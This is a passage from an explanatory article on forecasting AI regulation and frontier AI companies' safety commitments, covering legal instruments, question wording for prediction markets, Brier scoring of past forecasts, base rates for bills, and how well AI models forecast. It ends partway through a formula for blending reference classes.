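# Forecasting AI regulation and corporate safety commitments: which rules will be adopted, and which promises firms will make and keep

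## The rules, the commitments and how a forecast is scored

Forecasting AI regulation means estimating the probability that a government will adopt a particular rule for the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. The same methods can be used to estimate whether one of these companies will make a safety promise and whether it will keep it. California became the first US state with a law aimed specifically at advanced AI only in September 2025 (Tran, *Governing Frontier AI*, 2025), so forecasters have a short record to work from.

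Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *The new frontier*, by Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, describes these models as advanced, large-scale and general-purpose, and gives large language models as an example. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee contrasts them with conventional tools, which perform one specific task. A frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI. The term doesn't cover companies that only build products on someone else's model.

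"Most capable at a given time" is too vague for a law, so legislators have mostly used the amount of computation spent on training as a stand-in. California's act covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), and adds duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Master of Something's *The AI Regulation Map*. The laws of New York and Illinois use nearly identical definitions, as MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* explains. A fixed threshold identifies the most capable models less accurately over time, because more companies exceed it as training runs grow, and a company that finds a way to train a very capable model with less computation may stay under it. A forecast of whether "frontier developers" will face some duty therefore depends on which definition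 the question uses.

### The instruments

A statute is a law that a legislature has passed. It can create new duties for private companies and penalties for ignoring them, and it stays in place until the legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down. California's act, SB 53, is a statute. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the act as a system in which companies choose their own risk management practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check the companies' claims.

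An executive order is an instruction from the US president to federal agencies. It needs no vote, so a president can issue one in a day, and the next president can revoke it as quickly. It affects private companies mostly through powers that agencies already hold. The consultancy KPMG, in *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), lists Executive Order 14365 as a possible route for challenging some state AI laws, but the order itself repealed none of them.

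Agency rules are binding regulations that a ministry or regulator writes under a power granted by an existing statute. China has governed generative AI services largely through such rules since 2023. It has no single national AI statute, according to *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), a Caixin news article on official plans to speed up work on a comprehensive one.

International agreements can be treaties, which bind the states that ratify them, or political declarations, which have no legal force. In *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), the British Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The compact could be either, and a declaration is far easier to get than a treaty.

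A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general.

The last instrument is a company's own safety framework, a published policy stating which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do when a model has them. The company can rewrite this policy unless a law prevents it from doing so.

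Laws now cover companies' safety frameworks, so a framework may be voluntary in one place and legally required in another. The think tank CSIS, in *Toward a Federal Framework*, sees signs of a consensus on rules for frontier AI that centre on developers implementing and publishing these frameworks. AEI, another Washington think tank, defends this approach in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), arguing that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

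Outside audits are also both a legal requirement and a voluntary commitment. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) notes that Illinois requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits, while California and New York do not. The six signatories of the White House accord have promised to hire external auditors. The question of whether frontier developers will have outside auditors therefore mixes a duty under one state's law with a promise that the companies could drop, and evidence about one is little help in predicting the other.

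### Proposal, adoption, taking effect, compliance

Between an idea for a rule and a change in what a company does lie four events, which news reports often run together.

A rule is proposed when someone puts forward a text. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports on a draft in which Senate negotiators wanted a legal duty of care for AI firms, a federal power to block unsafe models and an override of state AI laws. Such a draft makes news while most of the process still lies ahead of it. That same month, the law firm Morrison Foerster observed in *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) that Congress had yet to enact any comprehensive AI framework.

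A rule is adopted when a legislature enacts it or an agency issues it, and a commitment is adopted when a company publicly makes it. An adopted rule takes effect when its duties begin to bind, which may happen years later or never. New York has enacted its frontier law, the RAISE Act, but AI Law Tracker, a compliance website, gives its effective date as 1 January 2027. In early December 2026, a forecaster therefore knows that the act has been adopted but can still ask whether its duties will begin on time. That question is fairly easy, since a delay would require a court order or a new federal law within weeks.

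Whether a company has complied with a promise depends heavily on how the promise is worded. The six signatories of the accord agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on the last day of the year and still have no completed audit twelve months later. Under the same list of dates, companies "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee by 31 January 2027, so a company that tries to meet that date and misses it has arguably kept its promise.

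Each step needs its own probability, as an invented example shows. Suppose a state legislator has introduced a bill that would require audits, and a forecaster gives it a 40% chance of adoption. If it passes, the forecaster sees a 75% chance that the requirement takes effect on schedule, and if it does, an 80% chance that a particular developer completes its first audit on time. The chance that the requirement takes effect on schedule is therefore 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30, and the chance that the developer also complies is 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24. The forecaster could consistently answer 40%, 30% or 24% when asked whether "audits are coming" to that state, depending on which step the question refers to.

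The 75% has to describe the situations in which the bill passes, and those may be unusual. For example, a strict bill that passes after a bitter fight is more likely to end up in court. The developer might also commission an audit without any legal duty, so 24% is not the overall chance that it has one.

### Where things stand

| Jurisdiction | Position in early December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
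| United States, federal | No comprehensive AI statute; a voluntary accord with six companies | Morrison Foerster; Stan |
| United States, states | Frontier AI statutes in California (in effect), New York (from January 2027) and Illinois (enacted) | AEI; AI Law Tracker |
| European Union | The AI Act, a statute, is in effect; its duties start on staggered dates | AI Law Tracker |
| Britain | No frontier AI statute; official testing of models relies on voluntary cooperation | Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee |
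| China | No single national AI statute; officials promise faster work on one | Caixin |

### What a probability claims, and how to score it

A forecaster who gives a bill a 65% chance of passing is claiming that about 65 of every 100 events they rate at 65% will happen. Forecasters are calibrated when their probabilities match how often the events happen. One failed bill cannot refute a 65% forecast, because about 35 of every 100 such events should not happen. Judging a forecaster therefore requires many questions and a rule for combining the results.

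The most common rule is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. Write p for the forecast probability and o for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score for one question is

(p − o)²

and lower is better. A forecast of 65% on something that does not happen scores 0.65² = 0.4225. A forecast of 1% on the same event scores 0.01² = 0.0001. Had the event happened, the 65% forecast would have scored 0.35² = 0.1225 and the 1% forecast 0.99² = 0.9801, close to the worst possible score of 1. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25 every time. (Brier's original version adds up the squared errors for "yes" and "no" separately, which doubles all these numbers, so scores from different sources are not always comparable.)

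Squaring the error has a useful effect: it makes honesty the best policy. Suppose the forecaster's real belief is that the event has probability q. The score to expect from announcing p is then

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first term on the right depends on what the forecaster announces, and it reaches its minimum of zero when p equals q. Exaggerating for effect, or moving the forecast toward 50% to look cautious, therefore makes the expected score worse.

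A low average score can mislead when events are rare. Suppose one of 20 bills passes. A forecaster who knows only that about one such bill in 20 passes can give every bill 5% and average 0.0475, far better than the 0.25 earned by giving every bill 50%. A better-informed forecaster might give three promising bills 30% each and the other seventeen 1%. If the bill that passes is among the three, the average falls to about 0.034. That improvement of about 29% over 0.0475 measures the forecaster's skill, while the distance from 0.25 mostly reflects how rarely bills pass. Comparisons between forecasters are only fair when they answered the same questions, or at least questions of similar difficulty.

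The Brier score also barely distinguishes between very small probabilities. If an event happens, the penalty is 0.9801 for a forecast of 1% and 0.998 for a forecast of 0.1%, although the forecasts differ tenfold. Some forecasters therefore prefer a logarithmic score for questions where the disagreement may be between 1% and 0.1%, such as whether states will ratify a binding treaty within a year. This score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, which is about 4.6 for the first forecast and 6.9 for the second.

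### Who uses the forecasts

Companies use forecasts to decide when to spend money on compliance. Suppose (the figures are again invented) that preparing for an audit law now would cost a developer $2 million, while a rushed effort after the law passes would cost $10 million. Preparing early is then worth it if the law has more than a 20% chance of passing, so the firm would make the same decision whether the forecast was 45% or 60%. Forecasts can also affect what companies lobby for. MultiState reports that OpenAI has endorsed the approach of the three state laws as the basis for a de facto national standard, which OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". That position makes more sense for a firm that does not expect Congress to legislate soon.

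Governments forecast one another's rules when they write their own. The three state laws contain clauses for a federal regime that does not yet exist. Morrison Foerster explain that a state agency may designate a federal standard at least as strict as the state's own, and a developer may then choose to follow it instead of the state requirement. In California and New York this covers only the reporting of serious safety incidents, while Illinois extends it to safety frameworks and audits. The clauses may also make a court less likely to find that a future federal law implicitly displaces the state regimes. They take little effort to write, so they are worth having even if the chance of a federal law is modest. In Britain, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said the government was exploring how a cyber security bill and the wider regime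 around it could cover serious AI incidents and near misses. Officials deciding how much to put in that bill have to judge how soon they will get another chance to legislate.

Investors make similar forecasts, but these are hard to infer from share prices. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the November 2026 midterm elections, in which Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) connects the fall to expected changes in AI policy. But a market-wide fall has many causes, and no one can work out from it how likely any one bill is to pass.

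Campaigners and their funders need a different estimate, of how much their work would change the odds that a rule is adopted. Team Human, a campaign that Hiscott and Hendrycks describe, demands an international agreement to slow AI development. A funder considering a grant to such a campaign might reasonably put the chance of an agreement at 2%. If the grant would raise that to 3%, it could do more good than a grant that moves a popular state bill from 80% to 80.5%, depending on how much each rule is worth. Forecasters can use a Brier score to check probabilities like the 2% or the 80% over many questions, but not to check the estimated change, because nobody observes what would have happened without the grant.

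## Wording the question, and how past forecasts of AI law turned out

A forecast can only get a Brier score if someone can tell whether the event happened, because the outcome has to be recorded as 1 or 0. "Will the US pass AI legislation?" is too vague for that. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts more than 1,200 AI bills that state lawmakers introduced in 2025, almost 150 of which became law. The bills cover deepfakes, biased decisions and rogue AI systems, and the media calls all of them "AI legislation". Two forecasters who agree completely about what lawmakers will do could still answer 99% and 5% because they interpret the question differently.

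Forecasters avoid this with resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide whether an event counts. Good criteria specify the actor, the act, the threshold, the deadline, the source that will settle the question, and how to handle edge cases.

Whether the US will require audits of AI companies could depend on Congress, the president, an agency or a state. Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?*, a market on a play-money site about a federal law displacing state AI laws, needed a later clarification that an executive order would not count. The act in question could also be passing a bill, signing it or starting to enforce it. The public forecasting site Good Judgment Open has a question about court orders against California's SB 53, *Before 10 October 2026, will a California state or US federal court* (2025). It counts even a temporary order against a single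 provision, but only if the order takes effect.

A question's threshold sets how much is enough for a yes. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI regulations. Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025) counted a moratorium of any length, even one that applied only to states taking federal money. The deadline needs an exact date, because some people read "by 2025" as the start of the year and others as the end. The source used to resolve the question can be an official record, such as the Library of Congress, or press reports, which may disagree.

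Edge cases are hard to list in advance. Legislators often rewrite a bill before passing it, so Manifold's *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?* excluded a version "gutted so much that it now essentially does nothing" but allowed smaller changes. Missing an edge case can be expensive. According to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025), traders bet more than $59 million on whether the prediction market Polymarket would launch its US platform before the end of 2025. In November the company opened the platform to a small group of testers. Traders disagreed about whether that made it "live", and the dispute went to a blockchain vote.

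### The 2023 question list

The grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), a long list of questions about AI. The part on regulation and corporate governance includes questions on whether the US or the EU will make leading labs report or cap the computing power they use, whether governments will audit or license labs, and how many labs will publish the conditions under which they would pause training. The list marks some questions as suitable for a forecasting tournament and others as possibly unresolvable.

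A few words can move a question from one group to the other. The compilers doubted that anyone could resolve how many labs will have let the Alignment Research Center's evaluation project examine a model before release by January 2026. They thought a tournament could handle the number of labs "publicly known" to have done so. (The project has since become a separate organisation, METR, so a very strict judge might have stopped counting when it left.)

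Questions on the list that no public record can settle would go to a proposed "resolution council", a panel that would give a subjective judgment. Examples are whether the US will pass a regulation "designed to slow A.I. progress", which depends on what lawmakers intended, and whether the EU's regulatory response is lax or stringent. The council makes it possible to include important questions like these, but forecasters have to predict the panel's opinions as well as the event. Some of the questions run to 2044, when the panel may have entirely different members.

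Several of the list's dates have now passed. A reader with the public record can mark six of its questions as follows.

| Question | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Will the US or EU require leading labs to report their compute usage by 2025? | Yes | President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports on very large training runs; comparable EU duties began in August 2025 |
| Will the US or EU require them to cap it by 2025? | No | Neither adopted a cap |
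| Will the US and China sign a treaty to stop a dangerous AI arms race by 2025? | No | They signed none |
| Will all leading US labs publicly agree to avoid training runs over a certain size by 2025? | No | They announced no such agreement |
| Will the same labs have a de facto agreement to do so by 2025? | Undecidable | Unannounced restraint may leave no public trace |
| Will the EU AI Act put general-purpose systems under some of the same rules as high-risk ones? | Undecidable without a judge | The act has separate chapters for the two, with overlapping duties |

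The "yes" on reporting depends on how "US/EU" is read. President Trump repealed Biden's order on the first day of his new administration in January 2025, according to a Lawfare podcast. The US therefore had a reporting duty at the start of 2025 and the EU had one at the end, but the two never overlapped, so the answer is "no" if "US/EU" means both at once.

A simpler threshold could have made the question on the EU act answerable. In *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?*, RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus whether the act would regulate foundation models at all. That question opened in October 2023 and resolved yes in July 2024. It had 92 forecasters, and the final forecast was 99%.

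### Four wordings of a US AI law

Kalshi and Polymarket are exchanges where traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 17 cents corresponds roughly to a probability of 17%. Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, part of the research institute RAND, collect probabilities without trading. All four have run questions about new US rules on AI, RAND's for 2025 and the others' for 2026. The questions' criteria differ more than their titles do.

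ClearMarket tracks the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket, and its page *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?* reproduces Kalshi's rules. To count, a bill must become law and restrict products that use large language models. It can do this by forbidding their creation, limiting how developers train them, barring them from certain uses such as dealing with customers, or restricting trade in them with foreign countries. A general embargo on a country does not qualify, but an export ban aimed specifically at AI software does. Polymarket's rules, reproduced in the site's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?*, have similar provisions on creation, training and use. They have no trade clause, but they count a law that requires human oversight of AI systems.

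Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* accepts either a law or an executive order. Manifold's question of the same name copies the criteria, which list mandatory risk assessments, safety evaluations and incident reporting as examples of what counts. The requirement must apply to a private company because its model is generally capable, not because of a specific application, audience or type of content.

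The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates or authorizes* could resolve "yes" only if a statute explicitly mentioned AI and created binding requirements aimed at it. Executive orders, agency rules under existing law, research funding and definitions alone did not count. If the criteria didn't cover a case, the organisers would decide it according to the criteria's "spirit".

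On a plain reading, the same event can count under one set of rules and not under another:

| Event | Kalshi | Polymarket | Metaculus | RAND Forecasting Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order requiring safety tests of the most capable models | No | No | Yes | No |
| Statute requiring frontier developers to assess risks and report incidents | Probably not | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
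| Statute barring some chatbots from serving minors | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Statute against publishing sexual deepfakes | Probably not | Probably not | No | No |
| Statute banning sales of language models to one country | Yes | Probably not | Only if it rests on safety and general capability | Probably |

The second row matters most for frontier AI. A federal version of California's act would make developers disclose their practices and report incidents without forbidding, limiting or barring anything, so it could pass while both exchanges paid out on "no". The wording has already been tested by a deepfake law, the Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images including AI-generated ones and became law in May 2025. Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025?* records that Polymarket's question for that year, which had the same four provisions as its 2026 question, resolved no. The White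 House accord of September 2026 would not count under any of the four provisions, because companies signed it voluntarily.

In mid-2026 the prices differed roughly as the wording would suggest. On 3 June ClearMarket listed Polymarket at 9% and Kalshi, whose question also counts export bans, at 17%. Metaculus stood at 21% in the summer, with 820 forecasters. Its question excludes rules for particular applications, which the exchanges count, but it includes executive orders, which need no votes in Congress. News about an order can therefore move the Metaculus forecast without affecting the others. When the White House said in May that it was studying an order to vet new models before release, Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question rose by about 12 points. Metaculus later listed a "watered down" order among the reasons for a lower forecast.

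A comment on that Manifold market shows how easily forecasters stray from the criteria. A trader who had used a language model to re-estimate the odds switched from betting on no to betting on yes, partly because a Senate committee had approved the GUARD Act, a bill on chatbot disclosures and age checks. Such a law would probably not meet the criteria, because it concerns a particular kind of product and its audience.

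But wording can't fully explain these prices. Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* shows the same Polymarket contract at 30% on 11 May, so it fell 21 points in about three weeks under unchanged rules. Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* shows Kalshi's contract at 32% earlier in the year. Given swings this large, the 8-point gap between the exchanges in June is weak evidence that traders had read the rules closely.

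### How the forecasts scored

Early in 2025, Metaculus' *Will the US pass a federal bill on AI regulation* had a community forecast of 65%, with a displayed range of 49% to 90% and only 25 forecasters. Some time after Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025) opened at the end of June, the forecast for the federal bill was 5%, with 126 forecasters. By mid-October, when Metaculus listed the federal bill question beside the one by RyanBeck and colleagues, the forecast was 1%, with 162 forecasters. The year ended without such a law.

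Two state AI safety bills did become law in 2025. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June but still had not sent it to the governor by late November. The forecast on Good Judgment Open's *Will the State of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)* (2025) then rose from about 31% to 58.8% in a single day, and the governor signed the bill in December. In California, Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* stood at 51% early in the year, with 10 traders. The governor signed SB 53 in September, and Manifold resolved the market yes on 4 October.

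| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal AI bill before 2026 (Metaculus) | 65%, early 2025 | No | 0.4225 |
| The same, later in 2025 (Metaculus) | 5% | No | 0.0025 |
| Federal AI legislation before 2026 (RAND Forecasting Initiative) | 1%, final | No | 0.0001 |
| Senate passes a moratorium on state AI rules (Good Judgment Open) | 3% | No | 0.0009 |
| RAISE Act becomes law (Good Judgment Open) | 31%, before the jump | Yes | 0.474 |
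| The same, a day later | 58.8% | Yes | 0.170 |
| California AI safety law in 2025 (Manifold) | 51%, early 2025 | Yes | 0.240 |

The excellent scores come from late forecasts. A 1% forecast is easy to make once most of a year has passed without a bill nearing passage. A company that had to decide in January whether to prepare for a federal law would have seen a forecast of 65%. The 3% for the moratorium may reflect even more hindsight. The question opened on 6 June, and the page showing 3% reports no change over the previous month, so the forecast probably dates from after the Senate removed the provision at the start of July.

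Two of the three early forecasts in the table, those for the federal bill and for RAISE, scored worse than a constant 50% forecast would have. Forecasters overestimated the chance that Congress would pass the federal bill and underestimated the chance that the governor would sign RAISE. Later events in Congress and New York fit this pattern, but there are too few cases to support a general rule, especially since forecasters got California right in 2024.

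That case was SB 1047, an earlier frontier AI bill that Governor Newsom vetoed on 29 September 2024. Shortly before the veto, Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* gave 77% to a veto, 17% to a signature and 6% to the bill becoming law unsigned. With three possible outcomes the Brier score adds up the squared error on each, which gives

(0.77 − 1)² + (0.17 − 0)² + (0.06 − 0)² = 0.0529 + 0.0289 + 0.0036 = 0.0854.

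Giving each outcome a one-third chance would have scored 0.667, so this was a good forecast. In a related market, the bill's chance of becoming law was 26%, close to the three-way market's combined 23% for becoming law with or without the governor's signature. Traders were less careful with Manifold's *Will California Senate Bill 1047*, which copied a Metaculus question that required the signature. It also stood at 23%, although the chance of a signature in the three-way market was 17%.

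Two other forecasts concern whether state laws will survive. The Manifold market described above, which had only 13 traders, put the chance of federal preemption by 3 January 2027 at 24%. Forecasters on Good Judgment Open at one point gave a 72.4% chance that a court would block some part of SB 53 by 10 October 2026, up 13 points in a month. The act as a whole was still in effect in early December, but the question would have resolved yes if a court had blocked even one provision.

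### Thin markets and few outcomes

Prices are informative when many people with money at stake have reason to correct them, which was hardly the case in these markets. On 3 June 2026, ClearMarket showed that traders had exchanged $31 on Kalshi's AI contract in 24 hours and $7,100 since it opened. When Polymarket's contract fell by 7 points in a day to 23%, Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* put the trading volume at about $150. In markets this small, one person with a strong opinion and a few hundred dollars may cause a price change that looks like a response to news.

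Traders also have little reason to correct a price that is slightly too high. In June, a "no" contract on Polymarket cost about 91 cents and would pay $1 at the end of December if no qualifying bill passed. A trader certain of that outcome could expect a return of just under 10% before any fees, but would have to lock up the money for seven months and accept the risk of an odd resolution. If the true chance of passage was 3%, the expected return was about 6.6%. A price of 9% is therefore compatible with informed traders believing the chance was much lower.

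Forecasting crowds that don't bet money have a different problem: people answer once and never return. In October 2025 the Metaculus page by RyanBeck and colleagues showed a 25% forecast for federally mandated safety checks on AI models before 20 January 2029, down from 35% some months earlier. The same page showed a 72% forecast that newly enacted US law would regulate powerful open-source AI more tightly than closed-source AI before 2028. That second figure hadn't moved, and only one person had joined its 64 forecasters. The two forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, since Congress could restrict open-source models without mandating checks, but the 72% looks like an old opinion that nobody had updated.

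The number of resolved questions is the harder limit. If one forecaster gives each of ten unrelated bills a 20% chance of passing and another gives each 10%, their forecasts imply probabilities of 0.8¹⁰ = 0.11 and 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35 that all ten fail. Ten failures would therefore favour the second forecaster by only about three to one. The actual evidence is weaker, because the outcomes of the Metaculus, Polymarket and RAND questions about 2025 mostly reflected the same inactivity in Congress.

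### Two expert exercises

Expert panels can forecast policies that no prediction market covers. In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had just called for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced AI, brought together about 20 experienced forecasters and specialists for two days. The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030 and asked experts which developments would lead to each. They turned these developments into questions, and mixed teams of AI experts, policy experts and forecasters gave probabilities. The published figures are medians of, on average, only five or six forecasts per question, and Metaculus warned readers not to treat them as authoritative.

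The participants thought "meaningful" US action before 2027 was unlikely, where "meaningful" meant reducing the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster by more than a trivial amount. They gave a 15% chance to limits on computing capacity by 2027, 7% to restrictions on how software can call AI models by the same year, and 15% to mandatory reporting of large training runs by 2026. They put the chance of restrictions on training compute by 2025 at 30% if a "moderate AI catastrophe" happened first and 10% otherwise. To count as a moderate catastrophe, a disaster only had to lead a senior official of one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to express concern in public, which helps explain why the participants gave one an 80% chance by 2030.

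On compute limits the low forecast looks right, as the US had none in early December 2026. The reporting forecast is harder to score because the result depends on how the question is read. Biden's order required such reports within months of the workshop, so a 15% forecast scores a poor 0.7225 if any requirement before 2026 counts, but 0.0225 if the requirement still had to be in force at the start of 2026. Participants also gave 50% to three of the largest labs jointly committing to constrain the development or deployment of AI capabilities before 2027. In May 2024 OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others promised at a summit in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that they would set. That counts as a yes on a generous reading, but not on a strict one that requires a limit that binds regardless of a company's own thresholds.

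RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports an online survey of 24 US experts in AI technology and policy, conducted in January and February 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer over several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's answers. Over three rounds, the experts judged how desirable and feasible 11 categories of legal and policy measures were. They considered comprehensive federal action against catastrophic AI risks unlikely within five to ten years, and by the end they had grown more sceptical about the feasibility of most categories. Mandatory audits and mandatory safety standards ranked among the least promising options, while voluntary standards and incentives to find and disclose risks ranked highest.

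The panel's expectation that progress might come from states and voluntary measures has held up so far. By the time RAND published the study in March 2026, California and New York had enacted frontier laws. Illinois then went further and required audits, a category in which the experts had little confidence. This is only mild evidence against them, because they judged whole categories and gave no probability for any one state. Nobody can compute their Brier score for the same reason. The panel's growing scepticism is also hard to interpret, because people in a Delphi study may change their answers after hearing a good argument or after noticing that they are outnumbered. *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, by Brandt and Segal, describes a broader survey that is also hard to score as a forecast. Almost all of the 350 experts agreed that governments are failing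 to keep pace with AI, which is compatible with many new laws or with none.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems that forecast policy well could cover hundreds of bills that no crowd of forecasters will look at. The best general evidence on their ability comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI models with human forecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101 (lower is better). Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, scored 0.081. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, so the institute projected that they would match superforecasters in late 2026.

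They did so slightly ahead of schedule. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models' scores were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. For the entry from the company Cassi AI, a test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data are consistent with equal accuracy but also with a small gap in either direction.

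Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024. The institute has to extrapolate from these scores to compare people with models that keep improving, and it planned a new human round for the autumn of 2026. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that superforecasters had a larger lead on questions taken from prediction markets. These questions are more like forecasts of legislation than questions generated from datasets are. Superforecasters scored 80.3 against 75.8 for the nearest AI, on a scale where 50 is coin-flipping and 100 is perfect foresight. These figures predate the parity result.

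On market questions, the benchmark gives forecasters the current market price, which they can simply copy. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reported in August that 442 of the forecasters tested had scored worse than that price, and that none reliably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. (With 527 tests at the usual 5% level, about 26 forecasters would appear to beat the market by luck alone.) This makes an AI forecast less useful where a busy market already exists, but it matters less for a state bill with no market, or with a market that trades only $31 a day.

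Tests on events that have already happened are easier to run but less trustworthy. A model trained after September 2025 may have read that Newsom signed SB 53. Telling it to forget does little to fix this, since *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites work showing that such prompts don't reproduce real ignorance. *AI forecasting in 2026* cautions against claims of parity with human forecasters that rest on such tests. It also reports that in live competitions, professional forecasters beat bots in each of the four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, although the margin in one quarter could have been due to chance. Those bots are now more than a year old, so the July result is the better guide to current models.

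None of these scores isolates questions about AI regulation, and too few such questions have resolved to compare forecasters on them alone. Automation may ease this shortage. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes and resolves diverse questions at scale, whereas earlier systems relied on recurring data such as weather and share prices.

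*Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) uses language models to estimate the chance that each of 99 bills will pass. In one version, eight AI agents discuss a bill for three rounds before a final step combines their views. The prompt includes the bill's summary and provisions, along with the share of past US bills in the researchers' data that became law (14 of 558, or 2.5%). Some versions also include up to eight earlier events. If the 99 bills pass at that rate, forecasting 2.5% for every bill would give a Brier score of about 0.024, so a model is worth running only if it scores lower.

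## How often bills become law, and how to start from that

The 2.5% in that prompt is a base rate, meaning how often events of the same kind have happened in the past. It is a sensible starting point for someone who knows only that a lawmaker has introduced the bill. Forecasters call the set of past bills used to calculate the rate the reference class, and choosing a different class can change the starting point more than tenfold.

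### Choosing the reference class

The most obvious class for a federal bill is all bills in the latest complete Congress, the 118th, which sat from January 2023 to January 2025. Members introduced 16,202 bills, according to the yearly tables in the official record of proceedings, the Congressional Record's *Final Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2024) and *Final Resume of Congressional Activity* (2026). Of these, 269 became law, or 1.7%. (The official tables need checking too. The one for 2023 counts 40 Senate bills among that year's laws, but the list printed after it names 11.)

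Rogers (2025), on the blog of the bill-tracking service BillTrack50, reported a higher rate for the same Congress, with 636 of 19,316 measures passing, or 3.3%. The 636 include 431 resolutions, most of which express an opinion or settle a chamber's internal business and can't create law. About 3.6% of bills became law between 2001 and 2015, according to data in Nay (2016), *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model*. A forecaster who used that as the base rate would start at twice the recent rate for bills.

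Even 1.7% is probably too high for a contested regulation. The National Archives' *118th Congress* lists the 240 laws from that Congress's second session, and at least 68 of them only named a post office.

A reference class of only AI bills is closer to the question but much smaller. In June 2026, the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed one enacted law, the Take It Down Act. It was one of 42 proposals in the tracker's sections on consumer protection and on restrictions for AI developers and users, a rate of 2.4%. None of the 23 proposals in the restrictions section had become law. Steptoe selects the bills it tracks, so these rates may differ from the rate for all AI bills in Congress.

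States pass a far larger share of their bills than Congress does. *How Predictable is Your State?* (Eidelman, Kornilova and Argyle, 2018) reports that states consider more than 100,000 bills a year and pass over 30% of them on average. For state AI bills in 2025, the share was about 12%, based on counts by Curl and Rozenshtein.

| Reference class | Became law or passed | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All measures in the 118th Congress, including resolutions | 636 of 19,316 | 3.3% |
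| Bills in the 118th Congress | 269 of 16,202 | 1.7% |
| Bills in Congress, 2001–2015 | 2,513 of 68,863 | 3.6% |
| Federal AI proposals in two parts of Steptoe's tracker, to June 2026 | 1 of 42 | 2.4% |
| Those that restrict AI developers and users | 0 of 23 | 0% |
| All state bills | – | over 30% |
| State AI bills, 2025 | almost 150 of more than 1,200 | about 12% |

A rate of 0 out of 23 doesn't mean that the next such bill has no chance. One way to handle a small class is to blend it with a larger one. If s of the n bills in the narrow class became law, and the broad class has a rate of b, the blended estimate is

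(s + k·b) / (n + k)

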